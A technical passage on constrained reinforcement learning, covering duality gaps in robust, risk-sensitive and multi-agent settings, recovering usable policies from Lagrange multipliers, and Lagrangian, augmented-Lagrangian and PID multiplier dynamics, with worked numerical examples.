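A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities exactly may want the budget to hold for every model in some set. In a robust constrained MDP, a policy's cost is its highest expected cost under any model in the set, and its reward is its lowest expected reward. The two worst cases may come from different models.

If the same unknown model applies whichever policy the agent draws, the worst-case cost of mixing two policies is their highest average cost under any one model. This is at most the average of their separate worst-case costs. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines a mixture's worst-case value more cautiously, as the average of its policies' own worst-case values, as if the model could change with the draw. The paper applies this definition to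 both costs and rewards, and proves that the duality gap is then zero under strict feasibility.

In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that there can be a duality gap when the dynamics are uncertain and only stationary policies are allowed. A policy then has a different occupancy measure under each model, so a stationary policy that matches a mixture of policies under one model may not match it under another. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had already noted that the usual duality proof fails in this setting.

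The counterexample amounts to a machine that is either running or resting. At each running step, the policy either keeps the machine running or tries to switch it to rest. An attempt succeeds with a fixed but unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step of rest the machine always runs again. The discount factor is 0.5, so total discounted time is 2. Each running step earns a reward of 1, and discounted resting time must meet a required minimum. In the terms used here, each running step also has a cost of 1, and the budget is 2 minus the required rest.

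If the success probability were known, every policy's cost would equal its reward. When it is unknown, the worst case for cost is that calls rarely succeed, while the worst case for reward is that they usually do. The values below are for a required rest of 0.1, which is a budget of 1.9.

| Policy | Worst-case cost | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 2 | 2 |
| Always call | 1.778 | 1.455 |
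| Call with probability 0.42 at each running step | 1.9 | 1.727 |
| Draw "always call" 45% of the time, "never call" otherwise | 1.9 | 1.755 |

The third row shows the best stationary policy. The dual value is 1.755, so the gap for stationary policies is 0.027, and the mixture in the last row closes it. The mixture has the same values whether or not the success probability can depend on the draw, because that probability doesn't affect a machine that never calls. The gap in this counterexample therefore exists only because mixtures are excluded.

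The paper's theorem is correct, but its numerical example is wrong. The example sets the required rest at 1 and reports a gap of 21/22. But even a machine that always calls can guarantee a rest of only 2/9, and the paper's formula meets the requirement by using an impossible calling probability of 8. When the required rest is strictly between 0 and 2/9, the gap is positive but never exceeds 0.028.

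Ma and colleagues object that Zhang's result redefines the problem by changing the policy space. Whether the policy space is limited to stationary policies matters here, though it doesn't in ordinary constrained MDPs. Requiring stationary policies is a restriction like those in the previous section, and an operator whose machine can remember one random draw has no reason to accept it.

The Lagrangian can be hard to maximise even when the duality gap is zero. Reward and cost have different worst-case models, so the problem no longer reduces to maximising the reward r − λc in one environment. Zhang and colleagues give an efficient method for one kind of model set, in which a fixed fraction of transitions may lead anywhere, and show that the usual step of picking the best action in each state fails for general sets. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes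 via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) proves that gradient methods can get stuck too. Even with only two models, the gradients for the objective and the constraint can cancel at a policy whose Lagrangian is worse than the best by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). At γ = 0.9 that is about 1.7, with returns ranging from 0 to 10.

### Two repairs that do without a multiplier

In Ma and colleagues' method, rectified robust policy optimisation, each update targets either the reward or a single cost, never a sum of the two. In each round, the method estimates the policy's worst-case reward and costs. If a cost is over budget by more than a tolerance, the next update only reduces that cost. If the costs are acceptable but the reward has fallen below the best recorded so far, the update only raises the reward. Otherwise, the method saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

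After T rounds, the shortfall in reward is guaranteed to be at most of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest distance between two models in the set. The tolerance on the budget contains a similar term. More training shrinks only the 1/√T term, so the bound can approach zero only if c is also small. In the running-and-resting example, c is 0.5. An earlier version of the paper left out c, and a discussion during review led to the corrected proof.

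The epigraph method of Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues turns the problem into a search for the highest achievable reward target y. For a given y, it looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

max( y − R(π), C(π) − d )

If the minimum is zero or less, some policy earns at least y within the budget, and the target can be raised. If the minimum is positive, the target is too high. This method works for an achievable set of any shape, so it can find policies that no multiplier selects. Each update follows the gradient of the larger current shortfall, which avoids adding conflicting gradients.

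The reformulation is exact, but the guarantee claimed for solving it was wrong. The claim was that every policy where the gradient method can come to rest minimises the larger shortfall. An erratum withdraws the main result because the proof replaces a minimum over a set with a minimum over its convex hull, and the two can differ. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two possible models, where a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 is a strict local minimum although another policy has a cost of 0.1. The paper also proves that finding a near-optimal stationary policy for a robust constrained MDP is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any stationary policy meets the constraints, even when the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs.

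The gradient method does work if each policy has only one worst-case transition model and episodes can start in every state. Ordinary constrained MDPs have only one model, so the epigraph method keeps its guarantee there. In the original experiments, it also found feasible, low-cost policies in randomly generated robust problems with five constraints, where the Lagrangian method sometimes found none. These results show that hard cases need not be typical, but an operator can't use them to tell whether a particular problem is hard.

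### Variance and the worst episodes

Mixing policies makes some measures of risk worse. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 50% level is the average cost of the worst half of episodes. Suppose one policy always has cost 0 and reward 0, another always has cost 1 and reward 1, and the CVaR budget is 0.5. If the agent draws the second policy with probability w, its expected cost and reward are both w. But when w is at most 0.5, all the costly episodes fall in the worst half, so the CVaR is 2w. For larger w, it is 1. The best mixture within the budget therefore has w = 0.25 and an expected reward of 0.25.

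For a multiplier λ, the Lagrangian is w − λ(CVaR − 0.5). Its maximum over w is always at w = 0 or w = 1, where it equals 0.5λ and 1 − 0.5λ respectively. The larger of these is smallest at λ = 1, so the dual value is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. Without mixing, the best reward within the budget would be 0 and the gap would be 0.5, so allowing every randomised policy halves the gap but cannot close it.

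Variance behaves in a similar way. A mixture's variance is the average of the two policies' variances plus

w(1 − w)(m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are their mean costs. Mixing is therefore harmless only if the means are equal. Suppose the second policy's cost is now 0 or 2 with equal probability, which gives it a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the variance budget is 0.5. The mixture's variance is 2w − w², so the agent can use the second policy in at most 29% of episodes and earns 0.29. The dual value is again 0.5.

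### Fixing a threshold makes the constraint linear

CVaR at level β can be written as a minimum over an auxiliary threshold t, where Z is the cost and (Z − t)₊ is the amount by which it exceeds t, or zero:

CVaR(Z) = min over t of { t + E[(Z − t)₊]/β }

For a fixed t, the expression in braces contains only an ordinary expectation, so its value for a mixture is the weighted average of its values for the policies in the mixture. A policy meets the CVaR budget if and only if it meets the fixed-t budget for some t. We can therefore solve an ordinary constrained problem for each t and keep the best answer. In the example, t = 0 gives the two policies modified costs of 0 and 2. With a budget of 0.5, the best mixture earns 0.25, which is also the optimal value of the dual, at λ = 0.5. Other values of t give a lower best reward, such as 0.17 at t = 0.25. The same method works for variance, which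 is the minimum over m of E[(Z − m)²].

The order of the steps is essential because the multiplier has to adapt to each threshold separately. If we instead fix λ and let the learner choose t and the policy together, it picks the t that gives the true CVaR, and the dual value rises back to 0.5.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* develops this approach for CVaR and a wider family of risk measures. It proves that the duality gap is zero at each fixed threshold t where the problem is strictly feasible. To extend this result to the full problem, it assumes that strict feasibility holds throughout some interval of thresholds around the best one. An operator can't check this assumption in advance because the best threshold is unknown. The paper suggests a heuristic search.

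The paper leaves open whether full strong duality holds unconditionally. If full strong duality means choosing t and the policy together for each multiplier, the two-policy example is a counterexample. Treated as a single state with two actions, it has bounded rewards and a strictly feasible policy, but its duality gap is 0.25.

Its risk measure also applies to the cost of single steps, weighted by the occupancy measure, not to the total cost of an episode. The two coin-tossing robots from the discussion of occupancy measures therefore have the same per-step CVaR, although one robot's total cost varies much more than the other's. A designer who worries about bad episodes needs the CVaR of the total cost. The threshold device still works for that, but the agent must track its running cost.

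In experiments on four simulated navigation tasks, the trained agents had zero cost over their last ten episodes, compared with 38 to 207 for an unconstrained agent. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 on one task and rose from 0.9 to 2.4 on another. The results show that the method can enforce a strict limit, but not how much of the lost reward was unavoidable, because the constrained optimum was not computed and the convergence theorem guarantees only a point where small changes to t bring little improvement.

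### Agents that cannot share a coin

With several agents, the constrained quantity for a mixture of policies may still be the average of its values for those policies, but agents that randomise separately cannot carry out the mixture, as in the matching game. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can create a duality gap in games where the agents may have different goals. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function called the potential changes by the same amount as that agent's return. Maximising the potential within the constraints gives a Nash policy, from which no agent can gain by deviating alone without breaking a constraint.

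Their counterexample has two agents with a shared reward, each choosing 1 or 2. They earn 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if they differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.5. If the agents independently choose 2 with probabilities x and y, the expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and the expected cost is xy. Within the budget, they earn the most at x = y ≈ 0.71, about 3.09. The dual value is 3.5, at λ = 1, where "both choose 1" and "both choose 2" have the same Lagrangian value. A shared coin toss between these two would earn exactly 3.5 at a cost of 0.5. With separate coins, the agents would disagree half the time and earn 2.75, less than the 3 they would earn by always choosing 1.

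Alatur and colleagues avoid the joint Lagrangian. Starting from a joint policy that meets the constraints, each agent computes its best feasible response while the others stay fixed, and the agent with the most to gain switches to its response. This repeats until no agent can gain much. With the others fixed, each agent faces an ordinary constrained MDP, so a multiplier works for each agent's problem separately.

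The result is an approximate Nash policy, which can be worse than the constrained optimum. If both agents start by always choosing 1, neither gains by changing alone, and they stay at a reward of 3. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) reaches the same kind of solution with agents that learn independently. It proves that a joint policy that nearly satisfies the local multiplier conditions is an approximate constrained Nash policy, so these agents can also stay at 3 when 3.09 is possible.

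## Getting a usable policy from the right multiplier

A zero duality gap means some multiplier gives the optimal value of the constrained problem, but the policy that training returns at that multiplier may still exceed the budget. In the three-policy example, mixing A and C closes the gap, and the best multiplier is λ = 1. There, A and C both have a Lagrangian value of 4, so training may return A, which has zero reward, or C, which has a cost of 10 against a budget of 4.

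### Why the policies tie

In a finite MDP with one budget, the achievable set is a polygon with deterministic policies at its corners. If the budget equals the cost of an upper corner, as with B at (4, 6), a range of multipliers selects that corner alone. Any other budget that limits the reward puts the optimum partway along an edge. The only supporting line there contains the whole edge, so every policy on the edge maximises the Lagrangian. An operator who sets the budget without knowing the polygon will almost always land on an edge, so ties are normal.

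The constrained optimum is always one of the tied policies, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If π* is the optimum, λ* is the best multiplier and the gap is zero, then

R(π*) ≤ R(π*) − λ*(C(π*) − d) ≤ g(λ*) = R(π*)

All the terms must be equal, so π* maximises the Lagrangian. An operator can use the same line to test any maximiser at λ*. The maximiser is optimal if it stays within the budget and, when λ* is positive, uses all of it. A and C both fail this test.

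In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári explains the problem through rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does. Always playing rock is still a poor strategy for her, because Bob could switch to paper. Only the uniform strategy leaves Bob nothing to exploit. In a constrained problem, the policy corresponds to Alice's strategy and the multiplier to Bob's. We should therefore look for a maximiser whose Lagrangian value stays the same when the multiplier is free to change.

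| Policy | Expected cost | Lagrangian at λ = 1 | Lowest Lagrangian for λ between 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| A in 60% of episodes, C in 40% | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Training at a fixed λ = 1 optimizes only the value in the third column, where A, C and the mixture are equally good. This objective does not lead an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to favor the mixture, and many algorithms output a deterministic policy by design.

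### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use an example to show how little we can learn from the right multipliers. A robot moves between three regions, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1, at least a third in R2, and as much of the rest as possible in R0. Each step outside R1 has a cost of 1, and this cost must average at most 2/3 per step. R2 has its own cost, defined the same way and with the same limit.

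The best policy chooses between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere. It spends a third of its time in each region.

With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, the penalised reward per step is, up to a constant, 1 in R0, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. The robot therefore goes wherever this reward is highest.

| Multipliers | Policies that maximise the Lagrangian | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 on every second step | R1 and R2 share half the time but need two thirds |
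| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R1 | No time in R2 |
| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R2 | No time in R1 |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Anything that avoids the lower-paid region | No time in that region |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in R1 or R2 | No time in R0 |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | Nothing singles out the best one |

The dual value is 1/3, which equals the best achievable share of time in R0, so the duality gap is zero. But the only multipliers that allow the right policy make all policies equally good for the robot, so finding the right policy still means solving the original problem.

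Szepesvári takes ties like this as evidence against Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising a single cumulative reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues likewise conclude that constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can. Both arguments concern policies that depend only on the current state. A robot with memory can solve the monitoring problem without randomness by repeating the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2.

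Another way to break ties is to add a term, such as a bonus for random behaviour, that gives each multiplier a unique maximiser, though this changes the problem slightly. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) uses such a term for language models, where the maximiser has an explicit formula.

### Mixing policies from both sides of the budget

Grontas, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024), in *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, warn that recovering a policy from the best multipliers is generally no easier than solving the original problem. With a single budget that is too gloomy, because two training runs are enough:

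1. Train once with λ slightly above its best value and once slightly below. In the example this returns A, with cost 0, and C, with cost 10.
2. Measure both costs, and give C the weight w that makes the average cost equal the budget: w = (4 − 0)/(10 − 0) = 0.4.
3. At the start of each episode, draw C with probability 0.4 and A otherwise, and follow that policy to the end.

The mixture spends the budget exactly and earns the dual value, 4, so the operator knows that it is optimal.

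The policies can be anything, including large neural networks. An operator who doesn't want to choose between them at random can run them in a fixed rotation, such as A, A, C, A, C, which averages exactly 4 over every five episodes as long as the order is unrelated to the conditions the agent meets.

With K budgets, a mixture needs at most one more policy than there are budgets. To find the weights, take a list of candidate policies with measured rewards R_i and costs, and solve a linear program:

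maximise Σ w_i R_i, subject to Σ w_i C_ki ≤ d_k for each budget k, Σ w_i = 1 and w_i ≥ 0

This program has K + 1 constraints besides the sign restrictions, so, like any linear program, it has an optimal solution with at most K + 1 non-zero variables. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) apply this fact to all the models produced by a training run in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*. They point out that a distribution over thousands of deep networks would be too unwieldy to use. Their procedure shrinks it to K + 1 networks that do at least as well.

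However, the program treats its inputs as exact. If the operator estimates each candidate's cost from a few episodes, the program will tend to select candidates whose estimates were low by chance. The operator should measure the selected policies again on fresh episodes before deploying them.

### Averaging the policies seen in training

The basic update rule produces a suitable mixture by itself. With η = 0.15 and a starting multiplier of 0, the three-policy example returns C twice, which raises λ to 1.8. It then repeats the cycle A, A, C, A, C, with λ passing through 1.8, 1.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 0.9. Neither A nor C solves the problem alone, but the cycle mixes them, with C making up 40%.

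Averaging over the whole run leaves a small excess from the first two rounds. After 102 rounds, C has appeared 42 times, for an average cost of 4.12. In general, after T rounds the average overspending is at most

(λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT)

because the multiplier keeps a record of past overspending. Here it is 1.8/(0.15 × 102), or 0.12. More rounds reduce the excess, and discarding the first two removes it.

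*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) turns this into a procedure for training on previously recorded data, with a stopping test. Each round, the procedure trains a policy for the current multiplier, adds it to an equally weighted mixture, and averages the multipliers so far. It stops when the difference between an upper and a lower bound falls below a tolerance. The upper bound is the dual function at the average multiplier, which takes another training run to compute. The lower bound is the lowest value of the mixture's Lagrangian over the permitted multipliers.

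For the repeating cycle above, the average multiplier is 1.2, so the upper bound is 4.8. The lower bound is 4, so the difference is 0.8 even though the mixture is already optimal. With η = 0.015, the average multiplier settles at 1.02 and the difference falls to 0.08. When the operator can measure rewards and costs exactly, the difference may overstate how far a mixture is from optimal but never understates it. With recorded data, both bounds are estimates, and an underestimated cost could let an unsafe mixture pass the test.

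### Turning the mixture into one policy

Storing every policy takes a lot of memory, as Lu and colleagues point out, and drawing one at random may be inconvenient. For an ordinary budget, the operator can instead average the policies' occupancy measures and use the result to compute a single stationary policy with the same expected reward and cost as the random draw.

In the monitoring problem, the robot can meet both requirements by mixing three Lagrangian maximisers. With probability 2/3 it returns to R0 on every second step and picks R1 or R2 with equal probability for the steps in between. It stays in R1 with probability 1/6 and in R2 with probability 1/6. On average it spends a third of its time in each region. Half of its time in R1 comes from the policy that always leaves and half from the policy that always stays, so after the conversion it leaves R1 with probability 1/2. The same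 holds in R2, and the result is the best policy.

Averaging the action probabilities directly gives a different result. In R1, only the "stay in R1" policy would stay, so the average policy stays with probability 1/6. It spends 3/11 of its time, about 27%, in each of R1 and R2, so it misses both requirements. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues write that drawing actions from the average policy reproduces the long-run behaviour of their method. That is correct only if the robot draws a whole policy and keeps it, or if the average is over occupancy measures.

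Kitamura and colleagues tested both kinds of averaging on randomly generated constrained MDPs with seven states and four actions. Averaging occupancy measures gave a near-optimal policy, but averaging action probabilities did not. Le and colleagues avoid this problem because they define their mixture as drawing one policy and then executing it, so their expected costs average correctly. Kitamura and colleagues' argument that the problem invalidates those results is therefore mistaken.

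Averaging the weights of neural networks is even worse, because a network's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, might choose "go" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The weights (3, 3) and (−3, −3) give the same policy, which chooses "go" 99.99% of the time, but their average, (0, 0), gives a policy that chooses it half the time.

A more promising approach is to train a new network to imitate the mixture. The operator runs the mixture, records the states and actions, and fits the network to predict the action from the state, giving later steps less weight if the problem is discounted. As the data grows, the recorded action proportions in each state approach those in the occupancy formula. The new network will not match them perfectly, so its cost needs measuring too.

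### Keeping the multiplier running after training

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept that the multiplier may never settle and use its movement to choose between policies during deployment. Their method has two phases:

1. In training, pick states and multipliers from across their ranges and teach a single network to maximise the penalised reward for whatever multiplier it receives as an extra input. The multiplier doesn't follow the update rule in this phase.
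2. In deployment, start with λ = 0, run the network for T₀ steps, measure the cost, update λ with the basic rule, and repeat for as long as the agent operates.

The multiplier keeps a running record of how far the agent is over budget. In the monitoring problem, λ₁ rises above 1 when the robot has neglected R1. The robot then goes to R1 and stays until λ₁ has fallen again.

The guarantee covers tasks that run indefinitely with a limit on a long-run average. It assumes that some policy is strictly feasible, that the rewards and costs in the constraints are bounded, that the network maximises the Lagrangian exactly for each multiplier, and that each measurement is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost. Under these assumptions, the average cost of the run meets the budget with probability one, and the expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best achievable, where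 B bounds the violation measured in one update. The theorem defines B for each constraint separately, but the proof needs a bound on the length of the whole vector of violations.

This guarantee is stronger than the one a mixture gives in the same task. A robot that draws "stay in R1" from the mixture never visits R2, while a robot that keeps updating its multipliers gives both regions their share in almost every run. The half of the proof about the budget also holds when training is imperfect, as long as the multipliers stay bounded. They do if the network reliably brings the cost below budget once λ is high.

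No single multiplier gives a policy that the operator could extract and deploy on its own. The agent must also be able to measure its cost while operating, so the method can't handle harms that come to light months later. And the guarantee doesn't cover any finite stretch of time. Total overspending can reach about T₀λ/η, where λ is the current multiplier. In the monitoring problem, with η = 0.5 and T₀ = 10, the robot can end up 20 steps short in each region. A smaller η brings the reward closer to the optimum but allows a larger shortfall. Most of that shortfall arises while λ climbs from zero, so an operator who knows roughly where λ will settle can reduce it by starting λ there.

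In a simulation with these settings, the robot's probability of staying in R1 jumped between 0 and 1 and never settled at the optimal 1/2, but its average time in R1 over 1,000 rounds was a third. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues compared this with 400,000 rounds of ordinary training, in which the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. In that run, λ₁ passed 1 at about round 382,000, but the policy reacted only at about round 390,000 because it had to relearn how to stay in R1. A network that already gives the best response to every multiplier avoids this delay and the extra constraint violation that comes with it.

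They also trained a robot to patrol four regions of a 10 × 10 square, spending at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 test runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. This is good evidence that the method can satisfy constraints in a continuous space, but it doesn't test the claim about reward, since the robot had no other reward to maximise and the requirements added up to only half its time.

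Agents that can see the same multiplier can use it to coordinate their choices, as they could with a shared coin toss. In the two-agent game of Alatur and colleagues, the best joint choice is "both choose 2" when λ is below 1 and "both choose 1" when λ is above 1. Agents that see the same λ switch together, so over time they can average 3.5 within the budget, while agents that randomize independently reach only 3.09. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), each agent keeps its own copy of the multipliers and compares it with its neighbours' copies. The paper proves that the copies stay close together, and that more rounds of communication bring them closer.

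### When the average is the wrong thing to limit

Mixing A and C meets a budget of 4 on average, but 40% of episodes run a policy with a cost of 10. Lu and colleagues consider this unacceptable in safety-critical applications, because the policy the agent draws may badly violate the constraint. Updating the multiplier during deployment has the same weakness, because it alternates between the same policies.

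*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) keeps the expected cost of every episode within a limit while the agent is still learning, by mixing each new policy with a baseline policy. An individual episode's actual cost can still go far over that limit. The less certain the operator is of a new policy's cost, the less weight that policy can safely have. If the operator knew only that C costs at most 12, for example, C could have a weight of 4/12 in a mixture with A, instead of 4/10.

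Converting the mixture to a stationary policy makes the total cost vary less when an episode contains many small decisions, as with the two coin-tossing robots. When the cost depends on one decision, as at the first gate in the two-gate problem, conversion changes nothing.

Constraining the average cost is right when costs add up and a low one can make up for a high one, as with energy use, machine wear and network load. There should also be enough episodes for the observed average to be close to the expected cost. If C costs exactly 10 each time, the average cost over 100 independent draws has a standard deviation of about 0.5, compared with 4.9 for a single episode. An average is a poor requirement when the harm is irreversible, or when different people bear the costs of different episodes, because one passenger's safe ride with A does not compensate another passenger injured by C.

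One of the operator's stricter options is to require every policy that runs to have an expected cost of at most 4. B is then the best of the three, with a reward of 3. The duality gap returns, and no multiplier selects B, so the operator has to find it another way, for instance by searching the policies saved during training.

A less drastic choice is to keep the average budget and also limit how often episodes go badly. Suppose each policy has the same cost in every episode, and at most 10% of episodes may be bad, meaning they cost more than 5. The best mixture then runs C in 10% of episodes, B in 75% and A in 15%, for an average cost of 4 and a reward of 3.25. It uses three policies, the most the bound allows with two constraints. The extra constraint also makes B optimal for some choice of multipliers. With a weight of 0.75 on cost and 2.5 on the chance of a bad episode, all three policies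 tie.

If the severity of the worst episodes matters more than their number, the operator can limit the CVaR of the total cost, provided the agent keeps track of the cost accumulated so far. For systems that never stop, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) limits a probability over the entire future. In that setting, the best multiplier generally depends on the starting state.

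The strictest option is a limit that every episode must meet. *Saute RL* (2022) aims for this by including the remaining safety budget in the state, so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out and stop before exceeding it, as long as a safe action is still available. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' multiplier also tracks how much of the budget has been used, but it reacts after the agent has exceeded the limit and relies on lower use later to restore the average.

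## Adjusting the multiplier during training

Most constrained reinforcement learning software updates the policy and the multiplier together in a single training run. The two may settle at the constrained optimum, circle it forever or move away from it. The outcome depends largely on how the frontier curves at the budget. The frontier is the upper edge of the achievable set and gives the best reward available at each cost.

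### Full retraining or one step at a time

Dual descent trains the policy until it maximises the Lagrangian at the current multiplier, measures the policy's cost, takes one step of the basic update rule, and repeats. Each step follows a true subgradient of the convex dual function, so small steps bring the multiplier close to its best value. However, every step requires a full training run, and on a straight edge, where policies tie, the trained policy still jumps from one corner to the other.

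Simultaneous updates take one or a few gradient steps on the policy before each multiplier update. They need only one training run, but the policy is never fully trained for the current multiplier. The measured violation is therefore not a subgradient of the dual function, so its convexity no longer guarantees convergence.

The usual remedy is to update the multiplier slowly. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) traces this advice to a 2005 proof by Borkar, in which the multiplier learns on a slower time scale than the policy. If the multiplier barely changes while the policy learns, simultaneous updates behave like dual descent.

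### How the frontier's curvature affects training

Versions of the two-gate problem show all three behaviours. Let p be the probability of passing gate 1, which is also the expected cost, and let R(p) be the expected reward. The budget is 0.3. With the same small step size η for both updates, training does this:

p ← p + η(R′(p) − λ)

λ ← max(0, λ + η(p − 0.3))

Both updates stand still at the optimum, where p = 0.3 and λ = R′(0.3). Near it, a small deviation grows or shrinks roughly as e^(zt), where one unit of t is 1/η updates and z solves

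z² − R″z + 1 = 0

The two solutions are the eigenvalues of the linearised updates. Deviations decay if the real parts are negative and grow if they are positive.

| Version of the two-gate problem | Reward R(p) | R″ | Eigenvalues | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same p at both gates, reward for passing gate 1 and stopping at gate 2 | p(1 − p) | −2 | −1 and −1 | Settles at the optimum |
| Agent can tell the gates apart, reward for passing both | p | 0 | i and −i | Circles the optimum |
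| Same p at both gates, reward for passing both | p² | +2 | +1 and +1 | Moves away |

On a strictly concave frontier, each extra unit of cost adds less reward than the one before. When p rises above 0.3, the marginal reward R′(p) falls below λ, and the policy update moves p back toward 0.3 even before the multiplier changes.

On a straight edge, the marginal reward is 1 at every p, so p rises whenever λ is below 1 and falls whenever λ is above 1. λ peaks when p falls back to 0.3, and p then keeps falling, so the cost and the multiplier move a quarter of a cycle apart. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag while training a simulated four-legged robot. Over a full cycle, p averages exactly 0.3. If the policy and multiplier updates both use the old values, the circle traced by p and λ slowly widens, but it stays bounded if the multiplier updates first and the policy update uses its new value.

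On a dented frontier, each extra unit of cost adds more reward than the one before, so if p drifts above 0.3, the upward push on it grows stronger. The policy moves to p = 0 or p = 1. At p = 1, the multiplier rises past 2 and drives p down to 0, where the multiplier decays to zero. Since p² is flat at p = 0, only noise moves the agent again.

Changing the multiplier's step size does not stabilize training in a dent, where R″ is positive. If the multiplier's step is α times the policy's, the equation becomes z² − R″z + α = 0. Its solutions add up to R″, and when R″ is positive, both have positive real parts for every α. On a concave frontier, a small enough multiplier step prevents oscillation, which occurs when α exceeds R″²/4. But if R″ is −0.1, the multiplier's step has to be at least 400 times smaller than the policy's. Training on a nearly straight stretch of frontier will therefore often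 oscillate before it settles.

For a network with many parameters, Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. When rewards are maximised, the matrix of second derivatives λ∇²C − ∇²R replaces −R″, and training converges to a policy that meets the constraint if this matrix is positive definite. At a strict constrained optimum, directions that leave the cost unchanged are already damped. Only directions that change the cost may lack damping, which is why the frontier's curvature matters.

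### Replacing the supporting line with a parabola

The augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic term of strength ρ:

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (ρ/2)(C(π) − d)²

For an upper limit on cost, the penalty switches off once the cost is more than λ/ρ below the limit, so training doesn't raise a safe policy's cost towards the limit.

When both gates have the same p and the reward is for passing both, the quadratic term changes the curvature from 2 to 2 − ρ. The optimum becomes stable when ρ exceeds 2, and at ρ = 4 both eigenvalues are −1, as on the concave frontier. At λ = 0.6, the plain Lagrangian is 0.09 at p = 0.3, 0.18 at p = 0 and 0.58 at p = 1. With ρ = 4, the value at p = 0.3 is still 0.09, but the values at p = 0 and p = 1 drop to 0.045 and −0.4.

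On the graph of cost and reward, the supporting line is now an upward-opening parabola. It can touch a point in a dent in the frontier, which no line could, if it curves more sharply than the frontier does there. In the three-policy example, no weight on a linear penalty selects policy B at (4, 3). With the parabola, at ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.92, B scores 3, policy A scores 2.88 and policy C scores 2.68, so B is selected.

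The parabola lets an augmented Lagrangian find the best policy in the class, but a mixture of policies can earn more. With identical gates and a budget of 0.3, the best policy in the class earns 0.09, while drawing one policy per episode would earn 0.3. An augmented Lagrangian is therefore useful when mixing is impossible or unacceptable.

The squared expected cost isn't a sum over time steps, but its gradient is still easy to use. Each policy step is an ordinary one with reward r − wc, where

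w = max(0, λ + ρ(C − d))

and C is the latest measured cost. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out the difficulty this creates. The weight w changes as the policy does, so the agent has no fixed reward function, and standard tools such as the Bellman equation don't apply directly. Making ρ very large is no solution either, because the optimisation then becomes ill-conditioned.

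### Proportional and derivative control

The formula for w adds a multiple of the current violation to a multiplier that accumulates past ones. Control engineers call this proportional-integral (PI) control. Stooke and colleagues reached it from the control side and added a third term, which makes a PID controller:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I I + K_D max(0, C − C_prev))

Here, I is the running total of violations, kept at or above zero, and C_prev is the previous cost measurement. The proportional term reacts at once to a violation and adds damping. The derivative term reacts to a rise in cost, even when the cost is still within budget. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the basic rule.

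Stooke and colleagues tested the controller on simulated robots from Safety Gym. On one task with a cost limit of 50, they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1 and four runs per setting. Proportional control reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise when K_I was above 0.0001, and returns stayed high when K_I was below 0.1. Proportional control also reduced the total cost above the limit during training, over a wide range of K_I, in all four environments they report. The basic rule can also suppress oscillation when K_I is large, but on another task the multiplier then swung between extremes and the return dropped. Adding a derivative term removed the initial overshoot in cost.

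Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, prove that the resemblance is exact under certain conditions. They study an "optimistic" rule, which adds a multiple of the latest change in the violation v = C − d:

λ ← max(0, λ + ηv_t + ω(v_t − v_{t−1}))

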